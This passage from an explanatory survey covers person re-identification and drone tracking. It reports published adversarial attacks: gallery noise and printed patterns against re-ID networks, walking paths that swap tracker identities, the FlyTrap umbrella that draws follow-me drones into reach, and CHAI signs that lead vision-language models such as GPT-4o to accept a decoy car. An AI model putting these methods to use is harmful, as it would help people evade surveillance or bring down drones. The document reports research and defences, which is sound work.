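| LTCC | Changed | 53.6% | 27.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
| LTCC | Changed | 60.9% | 33.3% | Nir and colleagues |

The comparisons within one benchmark are the most informative, because Market-1501 differs from the other two in much more than clothes. Even there, PRCC's same-clothes and different-clothes images come from different cameras, so the change of camera may explain part of the 25-point drop. All of these methods were also trained on images of people in several outfits.

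A network that has not been trained for changes of clothes does much worse. Nir and colleagues tested one such network, the widely used CLIP-ReID, and it put the right person first in only 17.5% of PRCC searches. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same design on PRCC itself, it reached 61.5%. The two studies may differ in other settings, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the dependence on clothes comes from the training images rather than the network's design.

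Xiao and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most affected the embedding. Their network accepts a written hint about whether the clothes have changed. With the hint "unchanged", it responded most strongly to the clothes, and with "changed" it responded to the outline of the body. When the researchers left the hint blank for one person in PRCC who had changed only their top, the network responded most strongly to the unchanged trousers.

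In *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, Kim and Kim (2026) plotted the embeddings of a network trained in the ordinary way. The images grouped mainly by clothing colour, and images of one person in different outfits ended up in different groups.

### Training a network to ignore clothes

*SCORE* (2026) lists several ways to reduce this dependence. One uses labels for each outfit. CAL, for instance, uses them to train a classifier to recognise outfits from the embedding, then penalises the network whenever the classifier succeeds. Other methods blank out the clothes in a copy of each image and train the network to treat both versions alike, or recolour the clothes so that colour no longer predicts identity. *Try Harder* (2025) uses virtual try-on software to generate training pictures of the same people in different clothes.

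Nir and colleagues train on unaltered pictures but choose harder comparisons. Each training batch includes different people who look alike, and pairs of images in which the same person looks as different as possible. With random choices, rank-1 accuracy on PRCC averaged 67.1%. Choosing only lookalikes raised it to 72.0%, choosing only dissimilar outfits raised it to 67.5%, and doing both raised it to 73.6%. On a set of celebrity photographs, the dissimilar outfits helped more than the lookalikes did.

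Kim and Kim try to remove clothing from the embedding geometrically. A language model describes the clothes in each training picture, and a second network uses these descriptions to find the directions in the embedding that correspond to clothing. If f is the embedding and G is a matrix whose columns are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the clothing part is

f_clothes = G Gᵀ f.

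Training then penalises any overlap between f and f_clothes, so that f keeps little information about clothes. This raised rank-1 accuracy from 70.6% to 74.4% on PRCC and from 52.2% to 56.1% on LTCC.

Ignoring clothes lowers accuracy when people haven't changed them, because clothes are then excellent evidence. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, CAL beat CLIP-ReID on LTCC by 3.6 points when clothes had changed and lost to it by 3.2 points when they had not. The written hint is meant to avoid this trade-off, but the operator has to know which hint to give. Wrongly telling the network that clothes had changed cut its LTCC accuracy from 88.2% to 86.1%. Wrongly telling it that they had not changed cut accuracy from 52.0% to 48.5%, so an operator who has to guess loses less accuracy by assuming a change.

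Methods that recognise people in changed clothes may be losing less accuracy when clothes stay the same. The method of Nir and colleagues is among the best with changed clothes and scores 100% on PRCC with unchanged clothes. PRCC is too easy in that condition to reveal a small loss, but the method also scores 93.8% on LTCC with a mixture of changed and unchanged outfits, against 81.3% for Xiao and colleagues.

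### Attacks on the network itself

The people in these benchmarks were not trying to deceive anyone, but researchers have also studied people who are. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) distinguishes evasion, where the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, from impersonation, where the attacker wants to be recognised as a particular other person. An attack is much easier if the attacker has a copy of the network, because a computer can then calculate which small changes to an image will move its embedding the most.

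Bai and colleagues used such calculations to alter the images in the gallery. Nobody wore anything special, and people could not see the changes. In one example, the similarity between two pictures of the same person fell from 0.83 to 0.11, while the similarity between pictures of two different people rose from 0.12 to 0.80. The main aim was evasion. When the attacker knew the network, the attack reduced mAP on Market-1501 from 77.5% to 0.4%.

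Earlier attacks on image classifiers tried to push an image over the boundary between two categories. Applied to the same re-identification network, that approach left mAP at 53%, because an image can cross a boundary and still be close to the person's other images. Bai and colleagues lowered mAP much further by directly attacking the distance between images. When they altered the images using a different network from the one they tested, mAP fell only to between 22% and 41%. Using three other networks together lowered it to about 15%.

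This attacker needs access to edit the stored images, and could use that access to delete them instead. In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a more realistic case, in which the attacker prints and wears an adversarial pattern, an image optimised to make a network err. They assumed that the attacker had a copy of the network and could take photographs from the surveillance cameras' positions. The pattern exploited differences between cameras to make the wearer's images from them less alike, so a query image from one camera no longer matched the same person in another.

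Five people wore the patterns at 14 positions, roughly five to ten metres from a camera. For evasion, the study reports that rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1%. The 87.9% is the network's ordinary score on 30 people filmed on a campus. The published drops imply that, at the test positions, the network matched all five people when they weren't wearing the pattern, so the attack was somewhat stronger than the reported fall suggests. Its effect also varied by position, and at one, nearly nine metres from the camera and well to one side, the network still matched the wearer 80% of the time.

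The same study tested impersonation with other patterns and a second network. The person being impersonated came first in 47.1% of searches, with rates ranging from 80% at the best positions to zero at the worst. Without the patterns, a randomly chosen person would almost never come first, because the gallery held hundreds of people. Five wearers are too few for precise estimates, but the effect is far too large to be chance.

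In 2020, Wang, Wang and colleagues returned to digital noise, again for evasion, in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*. They trained a second network to produce noise that reverses the order of the results, so that different people seem close and images of the same person seem far apart. The noise cut the rank-1 accuracy of AlignedReID, a strong network, from 91.8% to 1.4%. The same noise cut the accuracy of three networks it was not designed for from about 90% to between 15% and 32%. When the researchers limited how many pixels could change, the noise concentrated on the upper body, where a coat would be.

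It is still unclear which designs resist such attacks. Bai and colleagues found that a network called HACNN held up best against images made for other networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues found it the weakest of the ten networks they tested on Market-1501, with a rank-1 accuracy of 0.9%. Their noise was designed for HACNN, which explains some of the difference, but HACNN also did worst of the three networks tested with noise designed for AlignedReID.

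### Defences and their cost

Bai and colleagues also tried a defence in which they altered the training images in the same way as the gallery, added the altered copies to the originals, and retrained the network. Its mAP on the altered gallery rose from 0.4% to 74.1%. On ordinary images it lost only 0.8 points, while a weaker network trained on triplets of images lost eight.

The altered gallery images were made to fool the old network, so the recovery does not show how well the retrained one would resist changes calculated against it. An attacker who obtained the retrained network could calculate such changes.

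Later work has tried to make attacks apply more widely. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) aims at attacks that work better on unknown networks, and *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) aims at a single attack for several kinds of camera image. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) argues that most defences come from image classification and suit re-identification poorly, because re-identification networks learn distances between images instead of categories. It describes research on both attack and defence as still relatively limited.

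The printed patterns of 2019 may not work on current systems, because the two networks in that experiment scored only 75% and 78% on Market-1501. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee protection, and Wang, Wang and colleagues saw signs that more accurate networks could be easier to fool.

### Changing a coat and copying one

Someone who only wants to avoid being recognised does not need any of these techniques. CLIP-ReID's rank-1 accuracy was 17.5% when people changed outfits, while a different network's was 27.1% when they wore the printed pattern. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but ordinary clothes clearly did about as well as the pattern, and they require neither a printer nor a copy of the network. Wang, Zheng and colleagues dismissed changes of appearance because they might attract human attention. An elaborate disguise might, but hardly anyone notices a man taking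 off his coat indoors. When people change clothes, even the best methods of 2026 still fail in about a quarter of searches on PRCC and two-fifths on LTCC.

Changing coats camouflages a person, but unless the system rejects matches below a threshold, it will still put a stranger at the top of its list. The person who changed coats did not choose that stranger and may never learn who it was.

Impersonating a chosen person is harder than evading recognition, because the wearer's embedding has to land close to that person's embeddings. Evasion only requires it to move far enough from those of the wearer's other images, and almost any direction will do. In the digital tests of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, impersonation succeeded 74% to 78% of the time when the chosen person came from the same campus images, but only 56% to 69% when that person came from Market-1501, where the cameras and surroundings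 were different.

An impostor without access to the network could copy the other person's clothes, but would have to know what that person was wearing that day. The evidence that copying clothes would work is indirect but fairly good. Xiao and colleagues show that CLIP-ReID confuses people in similar clothes, and the colour-based groups that Kim and Kim found imply the same weakness. Training a network to ignore clothes makes both tricks less effective, though it may do nothing against a pattern calculated for that network.

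### Bodies, faces, times and places

Information about the body has so far added only a few points of accuracy, although evidence that does not come from clothes should help most. *QA-ReID* (2026) gave a network a map of the parts of each body as well as the ordinary image. This raised rank-1 accuracy when people had changed clothes from 55.0% to 58.2% on PRCC and from 34.0% to 37.5% on LTCC. In a comparison by Kim and Kim, methods that add pose, silhouettes or three-dimensional shape score between 57% and 62% on PRCC, against 55% to 58% for similar networks that use images alone. Larger networks with better general training have gained far more.

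Body shape may still contain more information than these results suggest. Nir and colleagues entered a 2026 competition that used overhead cameras, and no faces were visible. Their method reached 97.2% rank-1 accuracy using only depth images, which record distance instead of colour. But people kept the same clothes on, so the bulk of a coat or the outline of a hood could have helped identify them.

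Gait, the way a person walks, doesn't change when they change coats, but software needs a sequence of images to measure it. Faces are also more stable than clothes, but the camera needs a clear view of them. Hair is less reliable, and *MSP-ReID* (2026) tries to stop networks from relying on it as well as on clothes. *SCORE* notes that the need for such extra information limits how widely these methods can be used.

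Time and place come free with every image. Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, combine them with appearance in the same way as an analyst combines clues about a suspected dummy launcher. Time and place multiply the odds of a match by

P(time, place | same) / P(time, place | different),

where "same" means that both images show one person. If someone leaves one camera's view and a person in similar clothes reaches the next camera after a typical walking time, the ratio is above 1. An earlier version of the software left out the bottom half of the ratio, so it rewarded time gaps that are common among all pairs of images, and its time information was almost useless.

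That version still appeared to gain 2.3 points of mAP. The standard test doesn't count matches from the query's own camera, and the software learned to push images from that camera down the list. A simple rule that did only this gained 2.2 points. Using the full ratio and the rule together raised mAP by 5.6 points from 86.2%, and about 3.4 of those points depended on a real link between time and identity. Searches by appearance alone ranked the wrong person first about 5.7% of the time. Adding time and place corrected the first result in 4.2% of all searches and replaced a correct first result with a wrong one in 0.1%.

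To pass this check, an impostor in a matching coat must also appear at a plausible place and time, which is easy for somebody walking a short distance behind the person they are imitating. The gain also came mostly from searches in which the correct images belonged to the same stretch of video as the query. Time and place are good evidence over a few minutes, but people are usually still wearing the same coats then. By the next day, when many of them have changed, the time of a sighting is probably very weak evidence of who they are.

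## Camera drones that follow a person

A drone can follow a person who would walk out of a fixed camera's view. If it keeps the person in sight, it doesn't have to pick them out from among strangers later, so it depends less on their clothes. But the tracker also steers the drone, so a tracking mistake can make it fly the wrong way.

Many of these drones film their owners cycling or skiing. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports that US police departments also use them to follow people, and that stalkers misuse them. The technology is still improving. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest* (2026) describes a drone from a Purdue University laboratory that weaves between trees to keep up with someone, without GPS or a map.

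### From a box on a screen to a flight path

Follow-me drones usually rely on single-object tracking, the method described earlier for a robot that follows a person. The drone that Xie and colleagues built for their experiments works like this:

1. The user draws a box around a person on the live video, and that image becomes the template.
2. In each new frame, the tracker returns a box around the best match and a confidence score. The drone ignores the box if the score is too low.
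3. If the box is off-centre, the drone moves until the box is central again.
4. If the box is smaller than it was at the start, the drone flies forward. If the box is larger, the drone backs away.

Users have difficulty drawing an accurate box around a person in video from a moving drone, so a separate person detector corrects the box before tracking begins.

The fourth step lets the drone keep its distance without measuring it. In a simple camera, an object's height in the image is

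p = f × s / d,

where p is the height in pixels, s the object's real height, d its distance and f a constant that depends on the camera. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and a person 1.8 metres tall stands 12 metres away. The box is then 150 pixels high. If the person walks away until the box is only 120 pixels high, the distance is

12 × 150 / 120 = 15 metres,

and the drone needs to fly forward by three metres. It does not have to know how tall the person is, because their height has not changed since the first frame. It does not even have to calculate the distance, since it can simply fly forward until the box is 150 pixels high again.

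A tracking error can therefore make the drone follow the wrong person if the box jumps to somebody else, or fly to the wrong distance if the box changes size for some reason other than the person's movement.

### Why the box jumps to a lookalike

A tracker's box can jump to the wrong object even when nobody is attacking the tracker. Videnovic, Lukezic and Kristan (2024), in *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2*, call distractors, or objects that resemble the target, the major source of tracking failures. The risk is greatest when something hides part of the target but not a nearby lookalike. In one of their test videos, SAM2.1 follows a zebra in a herd until something partly blocks the view, then switches to a neighbouring zebra. In another, the box moves from one fish to a similar fish that swims in front of it.

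The tracker's memory can make the problem worse, because SAM2.1 saves each new frame even when the target is out of sight. At 30 frames a second, its six slots for recent frames fill up in a fifth of a second. If a bus passes behind an obstacle for longer than that, all six show a scene without the bus. In one test video, SAM2.1 failed to find the bus again when it reappeared.

Videnović and colleagues propose dividing the tracker's memory by purpose. Three slots hold recent views, which help the tracker adjust as the target turns or the light changes. Three more hold lookalike frames, in which a similar object was close by and the tracker still had the right outline. The first frame stays permanently. The tracker replaces its recent views about every half second, but keeps each lookalike frame until it has stored three newer ones. SAM2.1 also labels recent frames by age. Videnović and colleagues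 left this label off the lookalike frames because a picture that helps tell two zebras apart does not become less useful with time. Adding the label back lowered the tracker's score.

They tested the changes one after another on DiDi, their set of videos with many lookalikes. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combines how often the tracker is on its target with how closely its outline fits.

| Version | Frames on target | Overall score |
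|---|---|---|
| SAM2.1 | 88.7% | 0.649 |
| Saves nothing while the target is hidden | 90.3% | 0.665 |
| Also saves only every fifth frame | 91.4% | 0.667 |
| Also has a separate memory for confusing moments | 94.4% | 0.694 |

Almost half of the gain in frames on target came from saving fewer useless frames, a change unrelated to lookalikes. The memory for confusing moments accounted for the rest and for most of the gain in the overall score. Neither change required new training.

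The problem is only partly visible on standard benchmarks. ODTrack, which has a way of handling distractors, beat the similarly complex SeqTrack by 2% to 6% on three of them but by 15% on DiDi. A buyer relying on the standard benchmarks would hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal in a crowd.

The results for drones are encouraging, but the gains are smaller. On a large benchmark of ordinary videos, the new memory helped most when the viewpoint changed, which happens constantly when a drone circles someone. But on UAV123, a benchmark filmed from the air, the score for overlap with the true box rose only from 68.8 to 70.9, and another tracker, LORAT, scored higher. One likely reason for the small gain is that UAV123's videos contain fewer lookalikes than DiDi's.

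Computing power is another limitation. The largest version of the improved tracker processed about 12 frames a second on a powerful data-centre processor, which is far too big for a small drone. Videnović and colleagues also added their memory to two lighter trackers. EfficientTAM was then on target in 92% of frames, up from 82%, but EdgeTAM, which is fast enough to run on a phone, improved only from 82% to 86%. A small drone may therefore have to use a tracker that is on the wrong object, or on nothing, in about one frame in seven when lookalikes are common.

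Even the best version fails when the target and its surroundings look nearly identical. In one video, it followed a white rabbit for almost half the sequence, then lost it against an avalanche. Videnović and colleagues say such cases are very hard for people too.

### How two walkers can swap identities

Some trackers follow everyone in view at once and give each person an identity number. Surveillance cameras, self-driving cars and some drones use them. A typical one first finds every person in the new frame. It then predicts where each person it is already tracking should be, assuming they have kept walking at a steady speed, and pairs the people it has found with these predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Several popular trackers don't use people's appearance to do this.

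This works well until two people come close together and one of them changes speed. Imagine a runner who catches up with a walker and brakes just behind her. Their positions along the path, in metres, might be as follows:

| | Predicted position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| Walker | 9.9 | 10.1 |

The correct pairing has a total mismatch of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 metres. Swapping the two people gives mismatches of 0.2 and 0.3 metres, a total of 0.5, so the tracker gives the runner's number to the walker and the walker's number to the runner. Real trackers usually compare how much boxes overlap instead of distances along a path, but the logic is the same. If the police were watching the runner, they are now watching the walker, and the tracker still reports an unbroken track.

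Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, studied whether a person could cause such a swap on purpose just by choosing where to walk. In simulation, a computer-controlled walker calculated each step from full knowledge of a simple tracker called SORT and succeeded in every trial. When two simulated people crossed paths at random, SORT confused them in 0% to 15% of cases, depending on the scene. The calculated paths also worked against five other trackers in 45% to 93% of trials.

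Real people cannot calculate their steps so precisely. Volunteers who only changed speed at the right moment succeeded in up to 45% of attempts, but mostly failed against the most resistant tracker. Ordinary crossings produced swaps in 0% to 20% of cases, so the volunteers who changed speed were exploiting a mistake that some trackers already make fairly often.

Different clothes helped trackers that use appearance to tell people apart. On a rooftop camera, one such tracker, Deep OC-SORT, swapped the two people in 45% of attempts when both wore black and in 22.5% when one wore white. But appearance alone is not enough. DeepSORT, which matches people mainly by appearance, confused them in 22.5% to 30% of ordinary crossings even when their clothes were different. When two people overlap in the picture, each one's box contains part of the other, so their stored appearances can become mixed.

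StrongSORT, which combines appearance with a more flexible prediction of movement, was the hardest to fool. The volunteers never fooled it when the two people wore different clothes, and succeeded in at most 15% of attempts when they dressed alike. It was also the slowest of the six trackers in the main comparison. These experiments used a fixed camera and one mounted on a car, so the rates for a drone could differ, especially because the drone's own movement makes people's paths harder to predict.

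In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) caused similar switches by using sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera, so that the view drifted and the tracker lost the target's position. In simulated trials, the tracker switched to the wrong target 75.0% of the time and lost its target completely 18.6% of the time, for a total disruption rate of 93.6%. The rate was 95.5% in tests on a commercial drone.

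### An umbrella that brings the drone closer

With FlyTrap, which Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, the drone keeps following the right person but misjudges the distance. The person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and holds it towards the drone. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. A shrinking box normally means the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer.

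The earlier example shows how far it goes. The drone starts 12 metres from a person 1.8 metres tall and tries to keep the box 150 pixels high. Suppose the umbrella is one metre across and the pattern makes the tracker choose a region 60% as high as the umbrella. At 12 metres the umbrella is 83 pixels high in the image, so the box is 50 pixels high. The drone's estimate of the distance becomes

12 × 150 / 50 = 36 metres.

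It responds by flying forward, and in the next frames it repeats the calculation from closer in:

| True distance | Umbrella's height in the image | Box height | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 83 pixels | 50 pixels | 36 m |
| 8 m | 125 pixels | 75 pixels | 24 m |
| 6 m | 167 pixels | 100 pixels | 18 m |
| 4 m | 250 pixels | 150 pixels | 12 m |

At four metres the box is back to its original height and the drone stops, with an estimated distance of exactly 12 metres. Every estimate was three times too large. In general,

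final distance = starting distance × (umbrella height / person's height) × (box height / umbrella height),

which here is 12 × (1 / 1.8) × 0.6 = 4 metres.

A pattern that always makes the tracker's box the same fraction of the umbrella's height brings the drone only part of the way. To bring it from 12 metres to half a metre, the box would have to be 7.5% as high as the umbrella. Xie and colleagues instead simulated the view from a series of decreasing distances and optimised the pattern for all of them at once. As the drone approaches and its camera resolves finer detail, the tracker boxes a smaller and smaller part of this progressive pattern. The box never regains its original size, so the drone keeps approaching.

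The error is also hard to correct, because the tracker's search area shrinks along with its box and other people are more likely to fall outside it. Xie and colleagues digitally added the pattern to a video in which somebody else walked close by, and the tracker stayed on the umbrella. The optimisation had also maximised the tracker's confidence in the pattern, which makes the umbrella a kind of superstimulus.

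In one sense, the umbrella is a decoy that the target carries. The tracker follows a printed figure while the person stands directly behind it, so the drone's heading is right and only the size of the bounding box looks wrong on the operator's screen.

### Photographs and optimised patterns

A simpler way to shrink the box would be to print a small photograph of the person on the umbrella. Xie and colleagues compared their patterns with such photographs on four trackers, adding both digitally to aerial videos of people holding umbrellas.

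Their measure counts a frame as a success if the box lies inside the umbrella, covers less than a set fraction of the umbrella's area, and has a confidence score above a set threshold. They averaged the results over many settings, from lenient to very strict. A score of 50% can therefore be enough to shorten the distance considerably, and does not mean that the drone comes closer half the time.

| Test | Printed photograph | Progressive pattern |
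|---|---|---|
| Familiar people and places | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

With familiar people and places, the advantage of the optimised pattern was moderate and uneven. On MixFormer, the newest of the four trackers, it scored 78.7% and the photograph scored 46.3%, but on one of the older trackers it scored slightly lower than the photograph. A pattern optimised without the series of distances averaged 33.9%, slightly below the photograph. The photographs may have been at a disadvantage, because many of them probably did not match the video they were paired with. Xie and colleagues describe them as pictures of the person being followed, but report combining 16 photographs of four people in four places with each of six videos.

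When the person being tracked is new, a photograph of someone else matches the template poorly, so its score falls sharply. The pattern's score does not fall, although its designers had never shown that person to the computer. The pattern seems to produce an embedding that matches many different templates, so anyone who opens the umbrella can use it.

The scores for new people and new places are only roughly comparable with the first row, because each comes from only six or seven videos. The pattern even appears to do better in new places than in familiar ones, probably because those videos were easier. The drop to 34.0% when both the person and the place were new is large enough to suggest a real limit, but the photograph did far worse in the same test.

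### Tests with a real camera

Xie and colleagues then printed the umbrellas and tested them with the drone they had built. For safety, a person carried the drone instead of flying it, moving it forward until the box returned to its original size, as the flight controller would have done. The team repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, at a place and with a person they had optimised the patterns for.

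The two progressive patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial. The four patterns made without the series of distances never did, though nearly all of their trials ended within six metres. This matches the arithmetic, because the drone can stop at some distance from the umbrella if the box remains a fixed fraction of the umbrella's size.

The study also reports complete success at bringing the drone within nine metres, the range of a net gun. But if the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within that range. The half-metre result is much stronger evidence, although it comes from trackers whose inner workings the researchers knew.

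### Why human shapes carried over

The makers of commercial drones do not publish their trackers, so an attacker would normally have to optimise a pattern for one tracker and hope it worked on another. Xie and colleagues tested patterns on trackers they were not made for. The progressive patterns averaged only 4.0%. The patterns made without the series of distances averaged 13.1%, and the one made for MixFormer reached 18.2%.

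The MixFormer pattern looks roughly like a standing person. A computer search produced this figure while looking for an image that would make the tracker output a small box with high confidence. The progressive pattern for the same tracker is a series of nested shapes that don't obviously resemble a person.

A likely explanation is that different trackers share little except their task. Any tracker that can follow people has to respond to the outline of a person, so a small human figure tends to make each of them draw a small box. The cascade depends on finer quirks of one network that other networks may not share. An attacker therefore has to choose between a pattern that brings one known drone very close and a pattern that brings many unknown drones somewhat closer.

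The type of network is another possible explanation. MixFormer is a transformer, a newer design, while the other three trackers use older convolutional networks. Earlier research had found that patterns made for transformers tend to carry over better. The most human-looking pattern was also the only one of its group made for a transformer, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of looking human from the effect of the network type.

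### Three commercial drones

The same human-shaped umbrella was the only one that worked on commercial drones. Xie and colleagues ran ten flights with each of three models, this time with the drones flying autonomously.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
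| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

The study counts a drone as crashed once it comes within half a metre, because the person can then hit it with the umbrella. In one demonstration, somebody hit the HoverAir this way. In another, the Mini 4 Pro came close enough for a person to shoot a net over it.

The two small drones had a shorter distance to cover, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They had to close to a quarter of their starting distance. The same fraction would have brought the Mini 4 Pro to three metres, but it came within even six metres in only three flights. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cheaper drones lack some of the Mini's checks on tracking, and they noticed that the small drones rushed to catch up with the shrunken figure. A drone that approaches too fast may also overshoot its stopping point. Each drone made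 only ten flights, so the exact rates are uncertain.

There is good evidence that the pattern caused these approaches. A recording of the Mini's controller shows the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella as the drone descends and speeds forward. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. An umbrella with a similar range of brightness, made for one of the older trackers, also failed. But the tests on the commercial drones did not include a printed photograph, and a small picture of a person might have worked too, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on optimising the pattern.

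An attacker would also want to avoid attention from people. In a survey of 200 Americans, about four in five thought it normal to use an umbrella when it wasn't raining. Only ten picked the FlyTrap umbrella as the most suspicious when it was shown among eight ordinary ones. But they were comparing it with other umbrellas, and a person aiming one at a drone may look odder.

Shaoyuan Xie, the study's lead author, told UC Irvine (2026) that the findings should make people reconsider flying such drones in public or using them for policing. The university added that stalking victims could use the umbrella to get rid of a drone harassing them. The results are more relevant to stalking than to policing, because the tests covered consumer drones, which usually follow people from no more than 20 metres. Some police drones have zoom lenses that can follow a car from several kilometres away, and the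 researchers did not test the umbrella on one. They informed the manufacturers before publishing.

### Checking the box against other evidence

One defence is to check whether the tracker's box behaves as a box around a person should. Xie and colleagues tested several such checks. One raises an alarm if the box's shape and position don't change over time as a pedestrian's would. Another runs a separate person detector and a body-pose estimator, and raises an alarm if their results don't match the tracker's.

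Both checks caught the plain attack most of the time. The researchers then optimised new patterns to pass the checks as well as fool the tracker. The first check almost never detected the adapted pattern. The pose check still detected it about half the time, but it raised an alarm even more often for an ordinary umbrella. An alarm from the pose check would therefore be slight evidence of an ordinary umbrella rather than the adapted attack, and in the rain most of its alarms would come from ordinary umbrellas.

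These checks all examine the same picture as the tracker, and the attacker controls the part of it that matters. But making the adapted patterns required knowledge of both the check and the tracker, so a manufacturer gains some protection by keeping its checks secret, at least until someone takes the drone apart and learns how they work.

Other defences are less developed. Xie and colleagues knew of no method that guarantees a single-object tracker's accuracy under attack, or that trains such a tracker on adversarial patterns in advance. One existing technique cleans up altered images during tracking, but it is too slow for a drone, which is more likely to lose a moving person if it processes fewer frames.

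Software could check the drone's own movement against the change in its estimated distance from the person. In the example, the drone flies four metres, from 12 metres away to eight, but its estimated distance falls by 12 metres, from 36 to 24. If the estimates were right, the person would have to be running towards the drone while it was trying to catch up, which the software could treat as a warning. A progressive pattern might defeat this check by shrinking the box at a suitable rate. Xie and colleagues found in simulation that FlyTrap got past an existing check for unusually abrupt drone movements, but that check did not compare the drone's movement with the estimated distance, so the comparison remains untested.

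Measuring the distance directly would be more reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a laser scanner or a second camera to prevent identity swaps, because two people who overlap in a flat picture are often at different depths. The same equipment would help against the umbrella. A printed figure can look 36 metres away when the cloth is only 12 metres away, and a laser would measure the true distance. The drone could then stop approaching, even if its tracker was still following the wrong thing. The extra sensor would add weight and cost, which matter most on the smallest drones, the ones the umbrella most often brought within reach.

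## Trackers that take a description in words and read signs

A follow-me drone needs a user to draw a box around its target, which is impossible if nobody has found the target yet. A rescue team may know only that a missing man is wearing a grey shirt. Newer trackers accept a description like this and look for something that fits it. Many of them use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. These models can also read text in the picture, so a decoy may need only the right words written on it to fool the tracker.

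### How a drone looks for something it has never seen

Blei, Krawez and colleagues (2024), in *CloudTrack*, describe a system for search-and-rescue drones that works in three steps:

1. A detector on a server receives a simplified description, such as "person", and draws a box around everything that fits.
2. The server cuts out each box with a little of its surroundings and asks a vision-language model whether it matches the full description.
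3. If the model answers yes, the server sends the box to the drone. A light tracker on board then follows whatever is in the box until a person has reviewed the match.

The detector finds small objects well but makes little use of the details in a description. Given the description of an injured man in a grey shirt, it drew a box around everybody. The vision-language model handles details better, but one version needed about two seconds per object, which is too slow to follow a moving object.

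The onboard tracker's template is therefore a picture of whatever the model accepted as the target. If that was a decoy, the tracker can work perfectly and still follow the wrong object.

Blei and colleagues also publish an example of the model's instructions, which include "If in doubt, rather say yes." This is sensible in a rescue, where missing an injured person is much worse than a false alarm. But it amounts to a low threshold, which also makes the model more likely to accept a decoy.

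Some other trackers combine the description with the video instead of using a separate query for each object. *SEE NO EVIL* (Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque, 2025) describes networks of this kind. Given a phrase such as "red moving cars", they score each object in every frame between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to match the phrase.

### The civilian car with a police sign

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sign could fool CloudTrack. The drone's task was to find a missing patrol car belonging to the Santa Cruz Police Department in California. In their published example, the drone saw an unmarked police cruiser and a black civilian sports car. CloudTrack at first rejected both, the cruiser because nothing on it showed which force it belonged to. When the researchers digitally added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to the sports car, CloudTrack accepted that car, citing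 those words, and still rejected the cruiser.

The researchers assumed that an attacker would know the system's instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. A language model suggested wordings, and a search program adjusted the colour of the letters. The study used just over a hundred images across all its applications, and the CloudTrack images came from a simulator. The table shows how often each of two models accepted the wrong car.

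| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No sign, new images | 0% | 15.0% |
| SceneTAP, an earlier attack | 77.0% | 42.5% |
| CHAI, images used to prepare the sign | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| CHAI, new images | 91.0% | 66.5% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives a success rate of 95.5%. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study and still appears in the latest version's introduction, but the table shows the latest results. The earlier version also reported an 82.5% success rate for SceneTAP against InternVL, so CHAI's advantage on that model is uncertain. SceneTAP composes a new text for each image, so the researchers could not test it on unseen images.

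The sign worked almost as well on new images with GPT-4o but considerably less well with InternVL. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads better, which would mean that its reading ability made it easier to fool. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because success against InternVL rose by ten percentage points when the researchers added artificial rain to the new images. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more convincing, so a difference of that size may be mostly noise.

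The real patrol car was also missing from these scenes. The experiment shows that a labelled car can pass the check, but not that the drone would follow it instead of the real one. The researchers did not fly a drone after the car either.

### Why a label can outweigh shape and colour

The weakness predates these drones. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a handwritten paper label could change how CLIP, the company's image-recognition model, classified an object. In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

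CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, so that an image and its own text would have similar embeddings. The score of a candidate x for a description w is

s(x, w) = cos(φ(x), ψ(w)),

where φ(x) is the embedding of the image, ψ(w) is the embedding of the words, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they point the same way. The template is now a sentence instead of a picture.

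This allows searches for things nobody has photographed, but it also makes written words and visible objects directly comparable. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain in *Not What You Asked For* that text in an image can activate features similar to those of the words themselves, which then compete with the object's shape and colour. One likely reason is that captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading was a useful shortcut during training.

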